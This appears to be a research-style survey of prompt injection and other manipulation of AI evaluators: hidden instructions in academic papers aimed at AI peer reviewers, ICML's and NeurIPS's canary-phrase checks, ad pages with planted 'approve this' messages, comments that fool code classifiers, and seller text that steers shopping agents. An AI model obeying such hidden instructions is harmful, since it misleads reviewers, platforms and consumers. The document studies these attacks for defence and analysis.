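In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Jones (2026), in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, counts 17 such papers from 14 institutions, while Zhicheng Lin's commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* discusses 18.

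Lin found four types of prompt. The simplest is an order to be positive, and the most elaborate is a detailed framework for evaluating the paper. The detailed type may be more dangerous, because invented grading examples swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more often than explicit orders did.

According to The Decoder, most of the papers came from computer science departments at universities in eight countries, including Waseda in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Peking University. A KAIST professor called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI.

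The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026), a guest post on a publishing blog, defends the prompt as a trap that affects only reviewers who are breaking the rules, catching them and discouraging others. On this view, authors who include the prompt have done nothing wrong.

Lin rejects the defence that the prompts were traps for reviewers who used AI, because the prompts consistently served the authors' own interests. A trap also has to produce a sign that the person who set it can recognise. An order to write a favourable review produces one that looks like any other, so the author can't tell whether the reviewer used AI and has good reason to keep quiet. An author who only wanted to expose AI use could have asked for an unusual but neutral phrase instead.

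Rigged reviews also affect people who follow the rules. Some venues let reviewers put a paper into a language model, and AAAI ran one on every paper itself. If a conference has room for a limited number of papers and accepts one because of a rigged review, competing authors lose out too.

ICML's organisers agreed with Lin. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes their statement that a hidden prompt intended to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. ICML banned AI-written reviews that year, but the organisers held that this didn't excuse authors who hid such prompts. They compared it to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. They also said hidden prompts were acceptable if meant to detect AI use, an exception ICML relied on the following year.

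### The retraction of November 2026

The 2025 papers were preprints, which no journal had yet checked. In October 2026 the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published an article that still contained instructions telling an AI reviewer to write a positive review and avoid negative points. Jones reports that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn. The article's five authors work at Northeast Forestry University in China.

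On 19 November the publisher announced that it had retracted the article. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Times Higher Education, the prompt was in the data availability statement, and the authors confirmed adding it to the revised manuscript. Authors normally submit revisions after a first round of reviews, so they may have been aiming at the second round. The prompt then got past the editor and the production staff. Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read their assigned papers, authors who game the system, and publishers who leave critical steps such as copyediting to machines.

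The authors admitted the attempt, but their admission does not show that it worked. The journal retracted the article for breaching its policies, and the notice as quoted contains no claim that a reviewer used AI or that the prompt changed a recommendation.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research, found a hidden instruction in a figure of an SSRN preprint. The instruction was to write a review that was balanced but ultimately good. Such a review would include some criticism and so arouse less suspicion than unbroken praise. The instruction does not appear in the version a journal later published.

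Brown's case shows how easily an attempt could go undetected. Journals usually keep submitted manuscripts confidential, so if the authors remove the prompt before publication and never post a preprint, outsiders have nothing to find. The known cases come from authors who left the prompt in a public file, so their number is only a minimum and a poor guide to the total.

### ICML's phrase check

For its 2026 conference, ICML used hidden prompts to detect reviewers who used language models after agreeing to Policy A, which banned them. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, not directly visible to a human reader, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to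 a language model and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would probably contain both phrases.

The random choice of phrases protects honest reviewers. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs. If an honest reviewer happens to use ten of the phrases, those make 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the pair assigned to that paper is about 1 in 320 million. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. People also checked every flagged review, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it. A general detector such as Pangram's has no comparable guarantee, because it judges by writing style.

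The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all the reviews ICML received. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also found that 51 of the reviewers had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and they removed these 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of these violations. Many of its reviewers are "reciprocal reviewers", whom authors designate to review other papers in return for having their own reviewed. Of the 506 flagged reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for active submissions, some for more than one, and ICML rejected those submissions. The organisers' first announcement linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers instead of these 398, which they corrected on 26 March.

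The penalty is clearly a strong deterrent, but it also punishes a rejected paper's co-authors, who may not have known how the designated reviewer worked.

The gap between ICML's 1% and Pangram's 21% is not good evidence that ICML's reviewers were far more honest. The 1% is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B, where the organisers took no action, so the violation rate among Policy A reviews must be higher. The check also missed anyone who removed the instruction or reworded the model's answer, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may have caught only the most careless cases. Even so, a well-publicised check caught 506 people who had promised not to use AI, which suggests that careless use is common.

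In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed ICML's hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Frontier models mostly resisted the injections in the Wharton study, but those injections openly demanded full marks, while ICML asked only for two harmless phrases. A model could therefore insert ICML's phrases and still refuse to inflate a score. The phrase check also works only if models follow hidden instructions, which is the weakness manipulators exploit, so organisers will lose the check if developers fix it.

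### NeurIPS and the dispute over trust

NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook not to share submissions with any unapproved language model. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, shared his method with the NeurIPS organisers, who also hid instructions in papers to enforce the rule. The Transmitter reports that the instructions asked for telltale phrases ordinary enough to appear in a review written by a human.

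Some reviewers found the hidden text without using a chatbot. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents for reviewing, which makes some hidden text visible. When he found the instruction in one paper, he assumed its authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The organisers say they ask any reviewer who reports the text not to penalise the paper, but this can't help when a reviewer marks a paper down without saying why.

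The authors in such a case have done nothing wrong, but a reviewer who knows from ICML's ruling that hidden prompts can be misconduct has good reason to suspect them. Telling all reviewers in advance that the organisers plant prompts would prevent most of these errors, but it would also warn the people the check is meant to catch. That drawback seems tolerable, since ICML's check still flagged hundreds of reviewers after the method became known.

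Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. If the phrases were identical and ordinary, ICML's calculation doesn't apply to NeurIPS. An honest reviewer could use a common phrase by chance, and anyone who found the prompt in one paper could avoid it in the rest. The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the check less effective, so outsiders can't work out its error rate.

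The critics' main objection is about trust. Auer argues that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the relationship between organisers and reviewers, who work unpaid. Atito calls hidden prompts a poor mechanism that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review. Shah replies that researchers showed "overwhelming support" for the ICML check because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. Authors who receive such reviews also lose some trust, so having no check does damage too. However, the NeurIPS version let suspicion fall on innocent authors, a flaw that better design could fix.

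### How often chatbots obey

*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* tests whether AI reviewers follow instructions hidden in manuscripts, as both manipulators and organisers rely on them to do. It reports 5,600 experiments with ChatGPT and Gemini on NeurIPS and ICLR manuscripts published before November 2022, when capable chatbots were not yet widely available. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%.

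The study's framework has three parties with different incentives. Authors want their papers accepted and can plant instructions in them to get favourable reviews. Reviewers want to save effort and may give the paper to a chatbot. Organisers want honest reviews and can use the same mechanism protectively, planting instructions that mark AI-written reviews.

This study is more relevant to secret use than most of the grading experiments because of the systems it tested. A reviewer breaking the rules would probably use a general-purpose chatbot without the fixed rubric that Wanjura and colleagues gave their models. But the 78% and 86% figures measure how often the systems followed an instruction, not acceptance rates or score inflation. The study also reports that manipulation reliably steered the tone and recommendations of reviews.

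Instructions near the start of a paper consistently had more influence, whereas in the Wharton study the most effective position varied by model.

Peer review of medical papers seems vulnerable too. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) summarises an experiment published in *JAMA Network Open* that tested three AI systems on simulated medical reviews. Hidden instructions raised the quality scores given by all three. In some conditions, the systems went from recommending acceptance in no cases to recommending it in nearly all, and they also became worse at finding scientific flaws. The experiment did not include human reviewers, who might have questioned these verdicts.

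### From a hidden prompt to an acceptance

A hidden prompt can get a paper accepted only if a reviewer gives the file to a model, the model follows the prompt, the reviewer passes on the inflated verdict, and that verdict changes the decision. ICML has shown that some reviewers do give papers to models, and the experiments show that models often follow hidden prompts. Nobody has measured the last two steps in a real review process.

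If one of four reviewers gives a paper 8 out of 10 instead of 5, the average rises by 0.75 points, which is enough to put a borderline paper above an acceptance threshold. But chairs also read the reviews and may discount one that disagrees with the rest.

A high score on a paper with a hidden prompt wouldn't prove that the prompt worked. Biswas and colleagues cite 2024 work by Russo Latona and others, which found that AI-assisted reviews raise scores and acceptance rates in general. Some papers with hidden prompts would also have been accepted on merit. Lin also cautioned that the presence of a prompt doesn't show how often it changed an outcome. Authors' attempts to sway AI reviewers and reviewers' secret use of AI are both well documented, but no published figure establishes how many papers were accepted because of a hidden prompt, and the number could be very small.

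Conferences could use their records to produce a better estimate by searching past submissions for hidden instructions and, for each paper that contains one, comparing the reviews that look AI-written with the others. ICML also reserved the right to assign some reviewers to its two policies at random and compare their scores. That comparison would show whether permitted AI assistance makes reviewers more generous, but not how much of any difference was due to hidden instructions.

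## Advertising review and content moderation

At a large conference, several people usually review a paper over weeks, and a chair reads their reviews before deciding. An advertisement may get one automated verdict within seconds and start running without anyone having read it. Scammers also have less to lose than academics, since they can try to open a new advertising account under a different name if they lose one.

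### From submission to appeal

The supplement company first submits its "creative" (the image, video and text that users will see) and a link to the landing page. The platform's software checks both, along with data about the account. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026) lists account age, behavioural cues and campaign patterns among the signals that its models analyse. By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads (text ads that it assembles from an advertiser's headlines and descriptions) and blocking harmful ones at submission.

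The platform can check an approved advertisement again while it runs, users can report it, and an advertiser can appeal a rejection. People outside the platform write most of the material reviewed at each stage.

| Stage | What the evaluator reads | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | image, video and text | the advertiser |
| Landing page | the page behind the link | the advertiser, who can change it at any time |
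| Account history | age, past violations, identity checks, spending | mainly the platform, though the advertiser's conduct shapes it |
| Automated decision | all of the above, plus the criteria | the platform sets the criteria and threshold |
| Later re-checks | the current creative and page | the advertiser controls the content, the platform the timing |
| User reports | complaints about the advertisement | customers, but also rivals |
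| Appeal | the advertiser's explanation | the advertiser |

The account's history is the hardest of these signals for an advertiser to change, so an evaluator that weighs it heavily is harder to sway with wording. But such an evaluator will treat honest newcomers harshly, because their accounts look much like a fraudster's new one. Google also verifies advertisers' identities, which makes it harder to start over with a new account.

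### Cloaking

Some advertisers show the platform's reviewers a different page from the one customers see, a practice called cloaking. A web server can vary its response according to who seems to be visiting. Legitimate sites use this to translate a page or fit it to a phone. Advertisers who cloak use it to try to recognise reviewers and show them a harmless page. A cruder method is to wait for approval and then change the page for everyone.

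In such a case, the evaluator computes E(c, x₁), where x₁ is the harmless page, while customers see a scam page x₂. Its verdict on x₁ may be correct. Better judgement or stronger resistance to injections won't help, because the evaluator never receives x₂. The platform has to improve how it collects the page, by visiting as a customer would, returning later and following up user reports. An AI agent that browses like a person might help, provided the advertiser's server can't recognise it.

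Google counted more than 1.29 billion advertisements in 2025 under "abusing the ad network", its largest category of violation. Google's policies include cloaking in that category, but the count doesn't separate it from other abuses.

A scammer could also combine cloaking with prompt injection and show the hidden instructions only to the platform's reviewer. Outside researchers who visited the page would then find nothing suspicious, so the cases they do find probably come from less careful attackers.

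### A scam page with 24 hidden instructions

In December 2025, Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research group, described a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Clicking on the discount revealed a "Buy Now" button that led to a shop on another site. The page's code also contained text addressed to an AI system that checks advertisements. The text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and told the system to approve it.

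The attacker included 24 versions of this message. Some hid the text from human visitors, some disguised it to get past simple filters, and some repeated it in other languages. The attacker also labelled the methods in the code. This much effort was unusual, since 75.8% of the pages where Unit 42 found injections had only one.

Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack worked against a deployed advertisement checker. A heading in its article nevertheless calls this case a bypass, and many reports describe it as a successful bypass of AI review. The article doesn't name a platform that approved the page or an AI system that read it. If the advertisement did run somewhere, cloaking or an ordinary mistake could explain that as well as the hidden text could.

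The number of attempts suggests that the attacker was guessing, because someone with a reliable method would have little use for 23 others. If each version had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 24 worked would be about 21%. But the attempts aren't independent, because a model may read them all at once, and a page that states 24 times that it has passed review may look more suspicious than one that states it once.

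Attempts to get past AI moderation made up 9.5% of the attacker aims that Unit 42 catalogued. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output, often as a prank. (A description of the chart lists 5.5% for moderation, but the chart's shares would then total only 95.5%.) These are shares of the injections that Unit 42 detected, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of advertisers try to get past AI moderation.

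### Google's 99%

Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, compared with 5.1 billion in 2024 and 5.5 billion in 2023, according to PPC Land. Better detection or a larger number of bad advertisements could explain the increase of about 63% from 2024. Google says scammers now use generative AI to produce deceptive advertisements at scale. It linked 602 million of the 2025 total to scams and suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity.

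Google also says it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion advertisements before anyone saw them. This is a share of the advertisements it caught, so the figure would be the same whether it had missed 10 million others or a billion. Elsewhere Google says it blocked over 99% of "policy-violating ads", which sounds like a detection rate. Calculating one would require an estimate of the violations Google missed, for instance from a random audit of approved advertisements, and Google gives no such estimate alongside the claim.

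If Google stopped at least 99% of the 8.3 billion ads before anyone could see them, it removed at most about 83 million after people may have seen them.

Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). This count does not establish that Meta has a smaller scam problem than Google, because the companies run different kinds of advertising and count violations differently. A low count can also reflect poor detection rather than few scams.

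### Meta's move away from human reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply human reviewers. It gave these results from early tests:

- The systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into revealing their login details, none of which an existing review team had caught.
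- They caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They helped cut user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.
- One system reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

The last result is the most relevant to advertising, but also the most modest. It is more informative than a count of what the system caught, because it concerns what users saw. The system had identified a fake sporting goods shop by its use of a real company's logo, its unusually low prices and its suspicious web address. Scammers can't easily remove clues like these, because the logo and low prices attract the victims.

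According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares its AI systems with its most experienced reviewers and uses a system only once it consistently performs better than the current methods. People still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta says it tests for accuracy, consistency and fairness, but doesn't mention tests with content written to mislead the model.

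According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in June 2026 that language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned for AI to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025. Social Media Today (2026) interprets the plan more broadly than the other two summaries, as covering virtually all decisions on posts and advertisements.

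In Meta's tests, the language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, so if people were wrong in 5 of every 100 decisions, the models would be wrong in about 4.35. This improvement on ordinary content may not hold when content is designed to manipulate the models.

Some Meta employees said the company was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, and that the models had blocked or hidden harmless content. Meta rejects these criticisms. It also denies that its main motive is to save money, although the change could reportedly save billions of dollars a year. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the errors without knowing the error rates.

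Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini for this work before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The comparison of 60 evaluator designs showed that such a switch can make a review much stricter or more lenient even if accuracy barely changes.

Meta's wider plans to replace staff with AI have since had setbacks. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, reports that Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May but called off planning for a second round in November. Internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains executives had hoped for. The report covers Meta's whole workforce, so it doesn't show that Meta has slowed its changes to moderation.

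### One million advertisements

Even a low rate of manipulation can undo much of a good evaluator's work. Suppose advertisers submit 1,000,000 advertisements, 20,000 of which break the rules. An evaluator that catches 98% of those rejects 19,600 and lets 400 through.

Now suppose that one violator in twenty adds content that reverses 30% of rejections. These violators account for 1,000 advertisements, of which the evaluator would normally reject 980. With the added content, it approves 294 of those 980, so the number of violating advertisements that pass rises from 400 to 694. If every violator did the same, the evaluator would approve 5,880 of the 19,600 it would normally reject, and 6,280 would pass in total, almost 16 times the original number.

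These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 30% rate. At 1%, close to Subramanian's result for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, only 596 advertisements would pass even if every violator tried. The rate for advertisements may differ, though, and it could be much higher on a platform that uses a cheaper model to handle the volume.

Violators may also get more than one try. At a 30% reversal rate, each manipulated advertisement has a 31.4% chance of passing. With two independent tries, the chance of passing at least once would be 53%. Submitting the same advertisement twice wouldn't give independent results, but changing the wording each time might come closer.

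A figure like Google's could hide most of this. If the platform later removes 100 of the violating advertisements that passed, then without manipulation it catches 19,700 in total and stops 19,600 of them, or 99.5%, before anyone sees them. If every violator manipulates the evaluator and the platform still removes only 100 later, it stops 13,720 of 13,820, or 99.3%, but the number of violating advertisements still running rises from 300 to 6,180. More bad advertisements would probably lead to more user reports, and if the platform still removed a quarter of those that passed, the figure would fall to about 90%. The figure can therefore give some warning, but only about violations that somebody notices.

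### Posts and coded language

An evaluator that moderates posts often has less evidence than one that reviews ads, because a post may have no landing page, payment record or verified identity behind it. Its meaning can also depend on a joke or an earlier conversation. According to heise online, Meta's older machine-learning tools sometimes struggled with satire and changes in everyday language.

Drug dealers use code words so that buyers understand their posts but moderators don't. This changes how a post is presented without changing what it offers. Meta says its newer systems can understand regional code words, emoji meanings and slang, and it considers AI well suited to areas where opponents constantly change their tactics.

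That is plausible, since Meta can update a model faster than it can retrain thousands of reviewers. But if the model misses a new code word, it will miss it in every post until the update, whereas some human reviewers might guess the meaning from context.

### Malicious code with reassuring comments

Platforms also moderate software. The internet company Cloudflare lets customers run small programs called Workers on its network and uses language models to help find abusive ones. In March 2026, its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of repetitive notices to AI systems, in several languages, claiming that the code was safe. The notices were in comments, which are notes that the computer ignores when it runs the code.

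Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested whether such notices work. The researchers inserted different numbers of comments into 100 scripts that they had confirmed to be malicious or abusive, then asked seven models to classify them, making 18,400 calls in total. They did not name the models, but called the cheaper ones "non-frontier" and the strongest ones "frontier".

| Scripts | Malicious scripts detected |
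|---|---|
| No added comments, average | 67.3% |
| Comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 MB | 12–18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can make a model more likely to approve malicious code, while a large number makes it more likely to detect the code. But file size could explain much of this pattern. The models missed most of the malicious code in large files, with or without comments, and a given number of comments makes up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one. The scripts with under 1% comments therefore probably included many of the large files, and those with over 25% many of the small ones. A fair test has to compare files of similar size. In one such comparison that Cloudflare highlights, 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

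The results for individual models are better evidence that comments can deceive them. One non-frontier model detected 90% of the scripts without comments and 67% when they had 20. Another detected more scripts as the number of comments grew, reaching 91% at 1,000. One frontier model's detection rate rose from 67% to 76% with 1,000 comments. So the 24 messages on the glasses page could have helped or hurt the scammer, depending on which model read them.

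Large files seem to be the more serious problem. They typically contained a little malicious code among a lot of legitimate library code. The researchers also had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts to fit the models' limits, so a model may sometimes have missed the malicious part because it never received it. An advertising evaluator might similarly miss a misleading claim on page 40 of a long document, but this study doesn't show whether it would.

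With 1,000 or more comments, some frontier models stopped returning their verdict in the required format, which left the operator's software without a usable answer. If the software treats a missing verdict as an approval, an attacker can get a script approved without persuading the model. If it holds the script for human review, the attacker can still cause delays by submitting many scripts.

### Wrongful removal

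Every script in Cloudflare's experiment was malicious or abusive, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show how often the same models would reject legitimate code. One model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the comments were in Russian, which raises the concern that honest developers who write comments in Russian might also be flagged more often.

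False rejections can be numerous even when the rate is low. If the evaluator in the advertising example wrongly rejects 1% of the 980,000 compliant advertisements, it makes 9,800 mistakes, a third of all its rejections. If making it stricter in response to manipulation raised the false rejection rate to 1.6%, it would reject another 5,880 compliant advertisements, as many as the violators got through by manipulation in the worst case.

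Google says that better AI helped it reduce incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025. Its report doesn't give the underlying counts, so the drop could have been from 500,000 to 100,000 or from 5,000 to 1,000. Google probably learns of many wrongful suspensions through appeals, so it may miss cases where the advertiser gave up.

Some people try to cause false rejections. A competitor might plant text on a rival's page, or report the rival's advertisement for a violation that never happened. The report is then also a submission, written by someone with a stake in the verdict. If one person reports the same advertisement from many accounts, the reports can look like independent evidence.

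Google says Gemini helped its teams act on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in the previous year. Faster action helps people who report real scams, but it could also help malicious reporters if the evaluator accepts a complaint without checking the advertisement.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, allows platforms to automate their first decision on a piece of content but requires them to report errors, give reasons and handle complaints. Its definition of content moderation is broad enough to cover advertisements as well as posts.

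Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to report on their content moderation at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Small companies are generally exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. The Act doesn't require a separate error rate for content designed to mislead the tools, so a company can report good accuracy on ordinary posts without disclosing how accurate its tools are on manipulative ones.

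Article 17 requires a company to give a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts content or suspends an account. The company must tell the affected user which facts and which rule it relied on, whether automated tools were used, and how to challenge the decision.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't decide these complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This duty is wider than Meta's example of human involvement, since it covers a single removed post as well as a disabled account. But the Act sets no minimum time for staff to spend on a case. Someone who accepts an AI's draft decision after a few seconds adds little protection if the AI has read the same misleading material.

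Complaints are also much better at correcting false rejections than false approvals. An honest advertiser whose campaign is blocked has good reason to complain, while a scammer whose advertisement is approved keeps quiet. A user can report the scam and contest the platform's refusal to act, but only after recognising it as a scam. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

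A statement of reasons can help manipulators as well as honest users. An advertiser who learns which sentence broke the rules can correct the claim, or try to reword the same claim so that it passes. The Act partly allows for this by exempting "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to give reasons. A platform can therefore reject a mass scam campaign without explaining how it detected it, but it must first identify the campaign as deceptive.

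## Ranking of search results, products and job applicants

Search results, shopping recommendations and job shortlists have a limited number of places, so an item that gets a place takes it from another. Advertisement review is different because one advertisement can pass without taking a place from the others that pass.

### Half a point

Suppose a shopping app's evaluator scores five supplements on a 10-point scale and shows customers the top three. The seller of product D rewords its page without changing the product, and its score rises by half a point.

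| Product | Score before | Place before | Score after | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.9 | 1 | 7.9 | 2 |
| B | 7.8 | 2 | 7.8 | 3 |
| C | 7.7 | 3 | 7.7 | 4 |
| D | 7.5 | 4 | 8.0 | 1 |
| E | 6.8 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 |

D, previously unseen, now ranks first. C disappears from view although its page and score haven't changed, so its seller has no obvious way to learn why sales fell. If the app had listed every product above 7, the rewording would have changed nothing. The same half point would have left E in last place, so manipulation is most effective among items of similar merit.

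### Where a seller's text can act

An AI shopping agent first retrieves pages, usually through a search engine. A seller can influence this step by using the words that customers search for, as in search engine optimisation (SEO). Next the agent reads the pages and may follow instructions hidden in them. It then compares the products, and claims of popularity, expert endorsements and the order of the pages can affect the comparison. Finally it recommends a product and may cite its sources, which favours text that is easy to quote.

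*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that rewriting a page to attract citations can make search engines less likely to retrieve it. If an agent retrieves a page half the time and recommends its product in 20% of those cases, the overall recommendation rate is 10%. If a rewrite raises the 20% to 28% but lowers retrieval to 35%, the overall rate falls to 9.8%. An experiment that gives the page directly to the model would show a 40% improvement because it skips the retrieval step.

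The text that sways a ranking can also be on a page other than the one it promotes. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of an instruction planted on one page to promote a fictitious newspaper and suppress its competitors. Microsoft's Bing cited only that newspaper in up to 25% of trials. In 80% of the successful attacks, Bing didn't mention the page with the instruction, so a user would have had no reason to suspect it.

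### Early work on visibility in AI answers

Generative engine optimisation is the practice of adapting web content to AI search. According to Martinez, the name comes from a paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, first released in November 2023. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of the five, and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to text near the beginning of the answer. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered its share to 17.7%.

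The experiment can't support the promise of 40% more visibility in ChatGPT that marketers drew from it, because the model had already received every page and clicks and sales weren't measured. The experiment also didn't require added statistics and references to be true, so some of the gain may have come from invented evidence. The effect of adding citations depended on a page's original rank. The fifth-ranked page's share rose by 115.1%, while the first-ranked page's fell by 30.3%.

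*C-SEO Bench* (2025) reports that most such methods were largely ineffective across several tasks and subject areas, and that traditional SEO, which moves a page higher in the material the model reads, worked much better. Martinez argues that the two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. No study in the survey shows a stable effect across platforms and over time on whether AI search finds a page or what users do afterwards.

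Outright manipulation worked better in early tests. In the 2024 tests on Bing, instructions on a product's own page succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. However, the researchers had told Bing to search their own site, so it was nearly certain to retrieve the page.

### What moves a shopping agent

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI agents to buy one of eight products displayed in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they randomly varied the products' position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges across 500 arrangements, so they could separate the effect of each.

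They modelled the probability that an agent picks product j as

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ),

where Uⱼ adds up the contributions of the product's position, badges, price, rating and reviews. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform adds 1.06 to Uⱼ, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.9. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time then has a 24.3% chance.

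| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position mattered as much as the badge. All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could suddenly lose much of its business after a model update, even if the shop itself had not changed.

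Sellers control their descriptions more directly than their position or badges. The researchers had a language model rewrite one product's description in each category to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. The rewritten products' market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Only a quarter of the rewrites had a statistically significant effect, but those six gained between 9 and 23.6 points. If the averages weight all categories equally, these six account for about 90% of the total gain. A single rewrite therefore seems unlikely to help much, but a seller who can test many versions has a better chance of finding one that does.

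Market share doesn't show how strongly a sentence sways an agent, because several sentences can each win nearly every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore expressed the effect in money. They showed an agent two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price premium g at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent:

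PE = inf{g : S(g) ≤ ½},

where S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent chooses the product with the added sentence at premium g. Each product appeared first equally often.

When prices were equal, GPT-4o nearly always preferred a product with either a strong best-seller claim or a neutral factual sentence. The neutral sentence lost its advantage when the product cost 2% more, while the best-seller claim kept its advantage up to a premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A test using only equal prices would have missed this difference.

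| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Top best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by relevant experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Few left in stock | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0% | 0.3% |
| "9 out of 10 keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |

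Jev returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. A price-equivalent depends on both the sentence's effect on the agent and the agent's sensitivity to price. Claude Sonnet usually preferred the expert-recommended product at equal prices, so its low price-equivalent reflects strong sensitivity to price more than indifference to experts. The audit covered 113,472 trials, but each condition used only six pairs of products and several of the models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what newer agents would do.

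The first three sentences could be fair reasons to buy, since they are assumed to be true in the study and popularity is some evidence of quality. Relevance also affected GPT-4o's choices. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for one from experts in the relevant field. The two versions of the return-rate sentence contain the same information, yet the choice of wording offset a price difference of over a fifth for GPT-4o.

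### Relevance scoring in eight languages

Search engineers also use language models to judge how relevant a passage is to a query, partly to evaluate search systems. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models on a standard collection of queries and passages with human relevance ratings. They inserted text in Arabic, English, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. Some insertions were instructions to the evaluator, and others repeated the query, reworded it, or added natural-sounding but irrelevant text.

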